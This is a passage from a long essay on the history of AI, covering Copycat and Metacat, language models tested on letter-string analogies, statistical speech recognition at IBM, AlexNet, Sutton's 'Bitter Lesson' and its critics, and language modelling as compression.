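4. The failure sends the temperature back to 100, so existing structures break more easily. It also strongly activates Z in the Slipnet. The activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and from there to "first in the alphabet".
5. After some fruitless attempts, the program builds a bridge between the a and the z. This needs two slippages, from leftmost to rightmost and from first to last. On most runs the bridge never forms or soon breaks, but on this one it lasts.
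6. To fit the new bridge, the program rereads xyz from right to left, as a descending sequence. "Rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

The program had adopted one reading, detected that it failed, and replaced it with another in which every part had changed to match. Few programs of the time did anything like this. But the designers had written the general response to failure in step 4, and the concepts the program used to recover were already in the Slipnet.

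### What it answered over many runs

Because of the lottery, Copycat gives different answers on different runs. In the 1989 version wyz was rare, and the program more often answered xyd, yyz or an unchanged xyz. *Competing Models of Analogy* (Burns and Holyoak, 1994) reports that in the version Mitchell described in a 1993 book, xyd was the most common answer and wyz the second most common. When Bruce Burns gave people the same puzzle with xya forbidden, wyz was their most common answer, so Copycat found the insightful answer less readily than people did.

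Mitchell later published counts for another puzzle, in which abc becomes abd and the program must change mrrjjj in the same way. The obvious answer is mrrkkk. A less obvious one starts from the lengths of the groups, which go 1, 2, 3 just as abc goes up the alphabet. The last length should then become 4, giving mrrjjjj. In 1,000 runs, Copycat produced mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj only 42 times. But the average final temperature was lower for mrrjjjj (21) than for mrrkkk (43), which means the program had built more coherent structures behind the rarer answer.

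Hofstadter and Mitchell came to treat the final temperature as Copycat's own rating of its answer. This is interesting because it separates how good an answer is from how obvious it is. It isn't independent evidence of good judgement, though, because the designers decided which concepts were deep and how structures would affect the temperature. They also cautioned against strictly comparing how often Copycat gave each answer with how often people did, saying they were modelling flexibility in general rather than how people solve letter puzzles. That is reasonable, but it leaves few ways for the data to count against the model.

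### Metacat

Copycat kept no record of what it had done. It could hit the same obstacle again and again, and it could not explain why one answer was better than another. James Marshall, another of Hofstadter's students, tried to fix this with a successor program, described in *Metacat* (Marshall, 1999).

Metacat keeps a record of the important events in its processing. If it detects that it is repeatedly hitting the same obstacle, it can discourage the ideas that led there and try something else. It also stores each answer in a long-term memory, together with the themes behind it, such as seeing two strings as opposites. A new answer can then trigger the recall of an old one, and Metacat can compare the two in simple English. A user can also supply an answer and have Metacat work out a reason for it.

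Marshall reported several weaknesses, including needlessly convoluted rules for some changes and comparisons that missed the point of an answer. The writer James Somers, in his admiring account *Metacat* (2009), mentions that the program has tens of thousands of lines of code, though it works only with short letter strings. If self-monitoring is part of the core of intelligence, as the group came to think, the core was growing more complicated as they worked on it.

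### Who chooses the representation?

In the 1992 article *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter argued that most AI programs start after the hardest part is done. One program they criticized was BACON, which Herbert Simon and colleagues had used to rediscover Kepler's third law of planetary motion. BACON received a table of each planet's distance from the sun and orbital period, whereas Kepler had to find out that these were the quantities to compare.

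The critics also targeted the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner. To find the analogy between the solar system and an atom, SME takes in two sets of logical statements, one with facts such as the sun attracting a planet and the other with matching facts about a nucleus and an electron. It then looks for the pairing that preserves the most structure. The critics objected that whoever wrote the statements had already picked the relevant facts from everything known about suns and atoms, and had put both sets in a form that made them easy to match.

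A defender could suggest a separate module that turns raw information into such statements. Chalmers and his co-authors doubted that this would work, because the right description depends on the analogy. Someone who compares DNA to a zipper needs to think of it as two strands that separate, while someone who compares it to computer code needs to think of it as stored instructions. If no single description serves every purpose, building the description and finding the analogy have to happen together, each influencing the other.

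Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) rejected this in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception*. They defended a separate, general-purpose matching process and considered the idea of analogy as perception too vague to serve as a technical proposal. They have a point about separation, because two processes can influence each other without being one process. For instance, a program can describe a situation, try a match, and revise the description if the match is poor.

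Keith Holyoak, whose approach to analogy Hofstadter had also criticised, took up the dispute using letter-string puzzles. He and Burns adapted ACME, a program that builds a network of possible pairings and lets them compete until a consistent set wins. They restricted it to concepts that Copycat also has. On the puzzle of how to change kji, ACME's network had 421 units and 4,463 links, and its first answer was kjh, which is common among people and in Copycat's runs. On xyz it first gave zyw, which some people give but Copycat had never been reported to produce. When the researchers set it in advance to favour matching the start of one string with the end of the other, it gave wyz.

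Burns and Holyoak concluded that ACME could be at least as flexible as Copycat. But ACME was given much of the insight in the advance instruction, whereas Copycat has to work out that the strings should be matched in reverse. Still, the instruction did not spell out the answer, and the experiment suggests that much of Copycat's success comes from its well-chosen concepts, which another type of program can also use.

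Copycat escapes the 1992 objection in one respect. SME received a description prepared for each analogy, whereas Copycat starts every puzzle with the same Slipnet and has to work out which groups, bonds and bridges matter. But its designers chose the 60 or so concepts, the links between them and their depths. They say they gave high depths to concepts that, in their experience, often produce the best insights. They also built in the assumption that the example change replaces exactly one letter. Copycat can't add a concept, and it doesn't keep its adjustments from one run to the next.

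So the objection still applies to Copycat's concepts. The program builds its own representation of each puzzle, but only from concepts that people chose. In a world of letter strings, 60 concepts are enough. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary life, and acquiring concepts may be a large part of intelligence. Mitchell acknowledged in 2001 that the approach had yet to prove itself in realistic situations, which need far more concepts. She pointed to the grid-letter program and to another that makes analogies between objects on a café table, but those also work in small worlds with concepts that people supplied.

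### Apart from the mainstream

By the time of these disputes, Hofstadter had largely stopped talking to the rest of the field. In a 2013 Atlantic profile, Somers described him working with a handful of graduate students in Bloomington, Indiana. He was famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and self-reference, but had not attended an AI conference in about thirty years. Somers contrasted him with Ferrucci and Norvig, who had set his questions aside. Hofstadter was unimpressed by chess programs that beat grandmasters because he had learned nothing from them about how people play.

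The isolation was partly a matter of principle. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition does not describe its work as AI research, because its aim is to understand human minds rather than to make computers smarter. Its members are delighted when their programs make clumsy mistakes, if they are the kind a flexible system makes. This focus kept the group from chasing scores that explained nothing. But the group also faced little outside pressure to test whether its mechanisms worked on larger problems, and few researchers elsewhere had a reason to try.

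### Language models and the same puzzles

Mitchell revived letter strings as a test in 2020, when she tried them on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* Her puzzles included xyz, mrrjjj and a new one in which axbxcx becomes abc and the model has to change xpxqxr in the same way. GPT-3 solved some puzzles and failed others, and its success depended heavily on how many worked examples she gave it first.

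A stronger result followed in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu published *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which tested a later version of GPT-3 on several kinds of analogy. They wrote new letter-string problems and gave them to the model and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The simplest problems showed a change to one string and required the same change to another. Harder ones added complications such as doubled letters, reversed order, or a switch from letters to numbers. The model received no worked examples of the task. It matched or beat the students' average in most conditions, and both did worse on problems with more complications.

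GPT-3's results cast some doubt on one of Hofstadter and Mitchell's claims. They had argued that slippage needs concepts with definite centres, so that a mind can jump from one to another. Ordinary neural networks spread each concept over many units and, in their view, had no counterpart to slippage. GPT-3 is a network of that general type, yet it could often take a change made to single letters and apply it to groups of letters. It had no hand-built Slipnet or codelets, and it learned whatever it used instead from training on text.

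Mitchell suspected that the model relied on familiar material. The ordinary alphabet and sequences such as "i j k l" appear very often in any large collection of text. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis repeated the simpler problems with invented alphabets, which they printed at the start of each problem. They made some of these alphabets by moving a few letters of the ordinary one, others by moving as many as 20, and one by replacing letters with other symbols.

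Suppose b and u trade places in the alphabet, so that it begins a, u, c, d, e, and b comes between t and v. If "a u c d" changes to "a u c e", then "r s t b" should change to "r s t v". A solver who follows the printed order will get this right, but one who falls back on the usual alphabet may answer "r s t c".

Lewis and Mitchell tested people and three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People did well on all the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on the invented ones. When asked directly, the models could nearly always name the next or previous letter in an invented alphabet, so they had not simply misread the instructions. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making. In a follow-up, they varied number puzzles and story analogies and again found the models less robust than people.

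Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the invented alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because a model has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list. Language models of that period were poor at counting, so the researchers gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The model used this ability to look up positions, and its accuracy rose to roughly the human level.

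Whether this reply answers Lewis and Mitchell depends on what the test is meant to measure. People managed without a computer, so unaided GPT-4 clearly lacked something that people have. But if the test is meant to measure analogy-making, the reply is quite strong. Copycat never had to work out the order of the alphabet, because its designers stored each letter's neighbours in the Slipnet. A language model that can look up positions has roughly the same help, and it still has to work out which change to copy and how to adapt it.

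In 2025, Claire Stevenson and colleagues, including Mitchell, added a comparison with children. They used easier letter-string problems, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet and finally in a row of arbitrary symbols. Children and adults transferred their skill to the new materials without much trouble, but the language models did not. The children's success makes it harder to blame the models' failures on the difficulty of the task.

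In another study from 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues, including Webb, examined the inner workings of Llama 3, a network from Meta whose parameters are public, while it continued patterns such as "first word, second word, first word" with arbitrary words. They found that some components replaced the words with something like abstract variables, others predicted the next variable, and a third set turned the prediction back into a word. The task is far simpler than the xyz puzzle, but the finding is evidence that training on text can produce a small, general mechanism for abstract patterns that nobody designed and that researchers can partly describe.

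Newer models have since replaced those used in all of these experiments, so the failures are weak evidence of what a current model would do. Webb's group and Lewis and Mitchell also narrowed the puzzles by marking answers against one expected solution. Hofstadter had chosen xyz because it has several defensible answers, some of which people find deeper than others. A model could score 100% on the marked problems without showing any preference for deeper answers.

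### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter was slow to take language models seriously. In an article for The Economist in June 2022, he described asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions, such as when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model answered October 2016. He called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" because it did not know that it had no idea what it was talking about.

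A year later, however, he said in a podcast interview released in the summer of 2023 that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard, and that watching some of his core beliefs collapse had been traumatic. He had always thought computers could in principle rival human intelligence, but that this was too distant to worry about. Now he expected them to surpass people soon, and the thought depressed him every day.

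Hofstadter had believed that deep thinking needs loops, in which high-level ideas influence the processes that produced them, as they do between Copycat's Workspace and its Slipnet. Within a single step of a language model, however, signals pass through the layers in one direction only. The model does read its own output before producing the next word, which is a loop of sorts, but not the kind he had in mind. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a one-way network, and attributed this to his own naivety. He also said that the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books.

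Hofstadter was still critical of large language models in a July 2023 essay for The Atlantic. He examined a passage in which GPT-4, writing in his voice, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found it generic and wrong about the book's origins, and said he was baffled that insightful people wanted opaque systems to do their thinking for them.

Hofstadter no longer expects that machines will need something like his account of the mind before they can think, but he has not retracted his claim that analogy is the core of cognition. A language model might reach human-level thought by learning to make analogies, in which case he would have been right about the core but wrong about how to get there. Copycat remains a much clearer account of how an analogy might come about than anything a large network offers, but this clarity did not help it scale.

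## Speech recognition, image classification and learning from data

While Hofstadter and his students were refining Copycat, engineers were making faster progress with programs that explained very little about the mind. Between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, leading speech recognition researchers stopped writing rules about language and began estimating probabilities from recordings and text. Image classification changed in a similar way after 2012. Researchers in both fields had started from the reasonable idea that a machine needs the same knowledge as a human listener or viewer.

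### ARPA's speech programme

In 1971 a study group headed by Allen Newell, co-author of the General Problem Solver, proposed a five-year programme in speech understanding, and ARPA paid for it. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the targets. A system had to handle connected speech (speech without pauses between words) from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary on a restricted topic, while misunderstanding fewer than 10% of sentences.

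Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated its first system, Hearsay-I, in 1972. Separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning proposed and checked guesses about what the speaker had said. For spoken chess moves, the meaning module used the position on the board to reject moves that made no sense. Hearsay-I got 7% of words wrong on chess, for which the group had trained it carefully, but 45% over a wider range of tasks.

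In its successor, Hearsay-II, the modules posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other modules could build on them or post competing ones. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, give the example of a listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so has four possible phrases, including "tell Bob brings". Grammar and meaning help narrow them down. Hofstadter later modeled Copycat's Workspace on the blackboard.

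James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, replaced the cooperating modules with one mathematical model. His system, Dragon, used hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a chain of states that the listener cannot observe directly. Each state has a probability of producing each sound and a probability of continuing before the next state begins, so one chain can fit both slow and quick pronunciations. Dragon searched every path through its network. It got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but was 5 to 10 times slower.

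Bruce Lowerre, another student, combined ideas from both systems in Harpy. People wrote the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how neighbouring words run together, and a program took 13 hours to merge them into a network of 15,000 nodes. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence. Harpy moved through a recording from start to finish, keeping only the best-scoring path and those that scored nearly as well, so it typically had to check about 3% of the nodes.

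By the end of the programme in 1976, two other contractors had systems to test: HWIM from Bolt Beranek and Newman, and one from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

| System | Average number of possible next words | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II, simpler grammar | 33 | 9% |
| Hearsay-II, fuller grammar | 46 | 26% |
| SDC | 105 | 76% |
| HWIM | 196 | 56% |

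Harpy met the target, but the contractors had tested their systems on different topics, with different speakers and grammars. HWIM had to choose among about six times as many words as Harpy at each point. Erman and colleagues acknowledged that these differences made the systems extremely difficult to compare.

### The statistical approach at IBM

IBM sent people to ARPA's meetings but did not compete. It started its own speech group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, soon took charge. Jelinek (2009) recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company was worried about running out of customers for faster computers, and that somebody suggested speech recognition would need a lot of computing. Only four of the group's original members knew anything about speech.

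Jelinek and his colleagues treated speech as a message sent over a noisy line. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, and the recogniser receives a sound A. It should choose the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) / P(A).

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and pick the W that maximises P(A given W) × P(W). The first factor measures how well the words account for the sound, and IBM called the part of the system that estimates it the acoustic model. The second measures how likely anyone is to say those words, and the part that estimates it is the language model, a term IBM also introduced.

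Suppose the recording could be either "a grey day" or "a grade A". With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| W | P(A given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a grey day | 0.02 | 0.000006 | 0.00000012 |
| a grade A | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 0.00000003 |

The sound fits "a grade A" slightly better, but people say "a grey day" six times as often. Multiplying the two probabilities gives "a grey day" a score four times as high, so the recogniser chooses it. If the group had estimated P(W) from an egg wholesaler's letters, the recogniser might well have chosen "a grade A", and neither choice requires anyone to write a rule about weather or eggs.

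Estimating P(W) for ordinary English was harder. A linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. Instead, the group counted trigrams (three-word sequences) and estimated the probability of each word from the two before it. Raw counts fail when a sequence is missing from the training text. If "a grey" appears 40 times but is never followed by "day", the estimate for "a grey day" is zero and the recogniser can never produce it.

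IBM solved this by blending three estimates, based on the previous two words, the previous word alone, and no context. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first estimate is 0, "day" follows "grey" 1% of the time, and "day" makes up 0.1% of all words, the blended probability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0031. This is small, but because it is above zero, the system can still recognize the phrase.

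The IBM group considered its language model crude and was sure that grammar would improve it. They tried adding parts of speech, which did not help. In 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large number of sentences so that a program could learn grammar from the examples. They were willing to accept somewhat lower quality to get more sentences, and they preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists for the job.

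IBM's Tangora system, planned for 1984, had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and worked on real office correspondence. Its task was easier than ARPA's in other ways, since speakers had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. Tangora also kept some traditional phonetics, in a hand-compiled dictionary that spelled out each word in about 50 basic speech sounds. But the group no longer hand-wrote the rules for how those sounds vary, because the system estimated them from recordings.

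The group applied the same formula to translation, using the English and French records of the Canadian parliament, but a conference rejected its paper. An anonymous reviewer wrote in 1988, "The crude force of computers is not science." Statistical methods nevertheless came to dominate both fields.

### Shared tests and a single score

This was partly because sponsors changed how they paid for research. American sponsors had grown suspicious of work on language. John Pierce of Bell Labs had chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended US funding for machine translation, and three years later he published a sceptical letter about speech recognition. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* recounts that Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA (ARPA's new name), restarted funding in the mid-1980s, based on shared evaluation.

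Researchers now call this arrangement the common-task method. Every team gets the same training data, the organisers keep back a test set, and one agreed formula scores each system's answers. ARPA had set numerical targets in 1971, but without a common test no one could tell from the numbers which approach was better. The common-task method let an official who knew nothing about phonetics see which team was ahead and whether the field had improved since the previous year.

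The method needed large public collections of data. Jelinek asked DARPA for one in 1987, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. IBM would have been a poor host because owners of text would have charged such a rich company too much. An IBM researcher also organised a committee to agree on how to score programs that analyse sentence structure.

A common test gives outsiders a chance because the score doesn't depend on whether the judges like the method. But the score doesn't measure whether a method explains anything, and the test favours methods that improve with the kind of data the organisers provide. Copycat could hardly have entered such a contest, because its puzzles have several defensible answers.

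### ImageNet and AlexNet

Computer vision got its own common task in 2010, the annual ImageNet contest. Fei-Fei Li's team had built ImageNet by collecting over 15 million photographs from the web and paying online workers to label them. The contest used about 1.2 million of these images for training, in 1,000 categories. Systems were usually judged by their top-5 error, the percentage of test images for which the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses.

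Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 contest using neural networks of a design now known as AlexNet. Their top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won.

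The runner-up's system also learned from the training images, but its classifiers relied on researchers' hand-designed methods for describing small image patches. AlexNet started from the colour values of the pixels and learned its own descriptions. Vision researchers, including Marr, had spent years designing edge detectors. AlexNet wasn't given any, but after training, many of the 96 detectors in its first layer responded to edges at particular angles, and others responded to blobs of colour.

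AlexNet did start with some assumptions, the most important of which came from convolution. Each detector in the first layer processes a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and the network applies the same detector all over the image. This builds in the ideas that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in another. The designers also trained the network on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images, so that it would learn to give an image the same label despite such changes. People had labelled every picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged that a network needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have".

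Around the time of the contest, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the conference's reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a year or two after 2012. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three.

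### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, best known for his work on reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases it on four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress along these lines levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
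4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to take advantage of more computation.

His explanation is the falling price of computation. Over the length of a typical project, a researcher's computing power hardly changes, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that a general method able to use it overtakes the specialised one. The two approaches could in principle be combined, but researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

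Sutton's first example is chess, where a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching very deeply. Many researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed and objected that people don't play that way. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves had similar success at Go. His other examples are speech recognition and computer vision.

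Sutton's account oversimplifies the history. He describes statistical methods as having beaten knowledge-based ones in the speech competition of the 1970s, but Harpy, which had the best results in 1976, used handwritten knowledge and had dropped Dragon's transition probabilities. (Jelinek also called Dragon "clearly the best" of ARPA's recognisers, which is hard to reconcile with the published error rates.) Harpy does support Sutton on search, since its advantage over Hearsay-II came partly from examining more possibilities. Statistical methods won later. In chess, the team behind IBM's Deep Blue had spent years adjusting how it evaluated positions, with help from grandmasters. In these cases the winners relied more on computation and less on knowledge than their rivals did, but they still used knowledge.

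Four successes also can't show that the pattern is general. Sutton does not count the cases where researchers added computation and gained little, as happened when early search programs ran into the combinatorial explosion.

Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. He thinks they should build in only the methods that let a system discover such things for itself. This is a strong argument against isolating a core like Hofstadter's analogies or Newell's symbols, if isolating it means writing the concepts by hand. There could still be a simple core of another type. If a short, general learning method can produce everything else, that method would be a good candidate.

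### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the celebrated networks contain a great deal of human design. People built in convolution because objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and making a network learn this from scratch would multiply the computation needed for training. People also choose the architecture and training procedure for most problems, and they add knowledge to the system when they label millions of images. Brooks called ignoring this work "sleight of hand".

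Brooks's example of something missing is colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. A network trained for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, he argued, because they know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He thought building in a stage for colour constancy might be as sensible as collecting enough labelled images for a network to learn it.

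Sutton anticipated part of this objection. His essay says that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", so he accepts that they have some built-in assumptions. The disagreement is over how large a concession this is. Convolution is a general assumption that takes a few lines of code and applies to every object, while a program that defines cats by their ears and whiskers needs a new definition for dogs. That seems a real difference, although Brooks is right that no sharp line separates general assumptions from specific ones.

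Later work gave Sutton some support. In 2020 a team at Google cut images into square patches and fed them to a network without convolution. The network did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, but matched or beat them when trained on about 300 million. So convolution helped when data was scarce, as Brooks would expect, but mattered much less when there was plenty of it, as Sutton would expect.

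Brooks also objected to how much power the computation required. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, he wrote, while a human brain uses 20, and chips were no longer improving at their old rate. Companies have since kept increasing the computation they use, largely by buying more chips. More spending does not as easily answer his point that people can learn from a handful of examples where a network needs millions.

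### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats the ability to use cheap computation as a merit of a method. Sara Hooker, then at Google, thought luck had a lot to do with which methods succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had both back-propagation and convolution by the 1980s, but it took about three decades for most of them to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors work through instructions largely one after another and have to keep fetching data from memory, whereas neural networks mostly need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for purposes such as video games, are good at this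 kind of work, and researchers began using them for training in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that picked out cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Training AlexNet took five or six days on two gaming GPUs.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker suggests this helps explain why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long.

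The lottery can now work against the rivals of neural networks. Designing a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers optimised for methods that already had customers. Hooker cites capsule networks, which were an attempt to improve how vision systems represent the parts of an object. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A GPU would also do little to speed up Copycat, because each codelet depends on what earlier ones have built.

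Hooker admits that it is difficult to estimate how much of the success of neural networks was luck, because nobody can rerun history with different machines. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a history of language processing, recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. But if Hooker is even partly right, a proposed core's failure to scale between 1970 and 2020 is weaker evidence against it than Sutton's argument suggests.

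### Chomsky, Norvig and the meaning of success

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that the engineers had been measuring the wrong thing. At a 2011 MIT symposium, he said that work on statistical models of language relied on a novel notion of success, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He wanted principles that explain why languages are the way they are. He took physics as his model of a real science, as he had in a 2010 lecture quoted in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. On this view, a program that could predict the scene outside a window after watching years of video would not contribute to physics.

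Chomsky had also given technical reasons for dismissing such models. English speakers say "I never, ever, ever fiddle" but "she never, ever, ever fiddles". A trigram model predicts the verb from only the two preceding words, "ever, ever", which don't indicate the subject. A model that uses a larger fixed number of words also fails if the speaker adds enough evers. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig accepts this argument but points out that it applies only to models that predict from a fixed number of preceding words.

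Another argument came from the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Chomsky claimed that English speakers had never encountered either this sentence or its reversal, yet only the original is grammatical. He took this as evidence that grammar has nothing to do with probability. But Fernando Pereira trained a statistical model on newspaper text and found that it rated the original about 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, using only books from before 1955 in case Chomsky's example had slipped into the data, and still found the original about 10,000 times more probable.

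For Norvig, a model succeeds if it accurately predicts what people say and write, including sentences it has not seen before. He regards engineering success as evidence, though not proof, that a model has captured something true about language. He also thinks Chomsky's principles are often too tidy. Chomsky proposed that languages have a yes-or-no setting for whether speakers can drop pronouns, with Spanish set to yes and English to no. Yet English speakers often drop them too, as in "Can't complain." Even the spelling rule "I before E, except after C" does badly when Norvig checks it against a trillion words of text. It is right 75.3% of the time, while plain "I before E" is right 79.3%.

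Norvig admits that a big table of letter sequences would predict spelling much better than either rule without giving any concise insight into it. Another of his examples shows more clearly why such insight is useful. If each of n Supreme Court justices shakes hands with every other, the number of handshakes is n × (n − 1) / 2. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices is just as accurate for the present court, but it has no entry for ten. If Congress added a tenth justice, only the formula would give the answer, 45. Norvig offers this as a case where we prefer one version for reasons other than accuracy. It also suggests that we could test for what Chomsky wants by changing the conditions and seeing whether the model still works.

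The statistician Leo Breiman had described a similar split in his own field in 2001. He thought most statisticians assumed that a fairly simple process had produced their data and tried to estimate its details. A small minority used whatever complicated function predicted new data best, without expecting it to resemble the process in nature. This split is close to Marr's distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 theories, though Breiman was more willing than Marr to accept Type 2 theories.

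Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the most confident case for prediction in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They noted that physics has formulas like f = ma, whereas an incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages. They argued that language may have no elegant theory, and that researchers should "embrace complexity" and use more data. Google had released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of errors, but it was a million times larger than the carefully prepared collection one of them had used as a student, and they thought its size more than made up for the errors. They reported that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat elaborate models with less data.

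They also gave an example from images, a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the gap with material from other photographs. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs and quite well with millions. Encoding knowledge by hand, by contrast, was very expensive. One project had spent $10,000 per page to encode a chemistry textbook.

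Halevy and colleagues were right about data, but their advice about representations has held up less well. They recommended memorising phrases and relying on the words people already use, and warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in language are hard to learn and tend to lose information. Neural networks that learn such representations have since replaced the phrase tables in translation and the trigram counts in speech recognition. The networks predict much better than the tables did, but their parameters, like the tables, contain no explanation of English that anyone can read.

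## Language models and prediction

The neural networks that replaced IBM's trigram counts also estimate how likely each possible next word is, but they are far larger and train on far more text. People who scale up language models have picked out a single problem, predicting what comes next, and many of them expect most of what we call intelligence to come from solving it better. Describing scaling as the alternative to looking for a core is therefore a little misleading.

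OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data. He isolates only the goal of the training and leaves the data as varied as possible, whereas Hofstadter shrinks the problem to a small setting.

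### Prediction as compression

A language model works with tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that these probabilities determine how compactly a computer can store the text. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, 1/4 takes two and 1/1,024 takes ten.

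A technique called arithmetic coding achieves this. The sender starts with all the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them among the possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. The sender keeps the slice for the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the next token, and so on. With invented probabilities, the text "the cat sat" might go like this:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Slice that remains |
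|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 | 0.25 to 0.265625 |

The last slice is 1/64 wide and contains exactly the numbers that begin 0.010000 in binary. The sender transmits the six digits after the point. A receiver with the same model can compute the same slices, see where the number falls, and recover the three words. Slices rarely line up with binary digits this neatly, but the mismatch never adds more than about two bits to the whole message.

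A model that had assigned "sat" a probability of 1/2 would have needed only four bits. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have needed about 47.

The loss is the average negative log probability per token, here 6/3 = 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that power, which is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually use natural logarithms instead, which makes the loss 1.39 and leaves the perplexity at 4. The loss is also called "log-perplexity".

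Training a network to reduce the loss therefore trains it to compress text. A compression program can also be used to make predictions. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) turned the compression program gzip into a predictor by treating a continuation as more probable the less it added to the compressed file. They used gzip and a language model to fill in the missing half of photographs, row by row. Both produced incoherent results, but gzip's were much noisier.

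### The ideal predictor and AIXI

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that would be close to ideal for any data that a computer program can model. It uses every possible prediction program at once. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The probability of a sequence x is then the weighted sum

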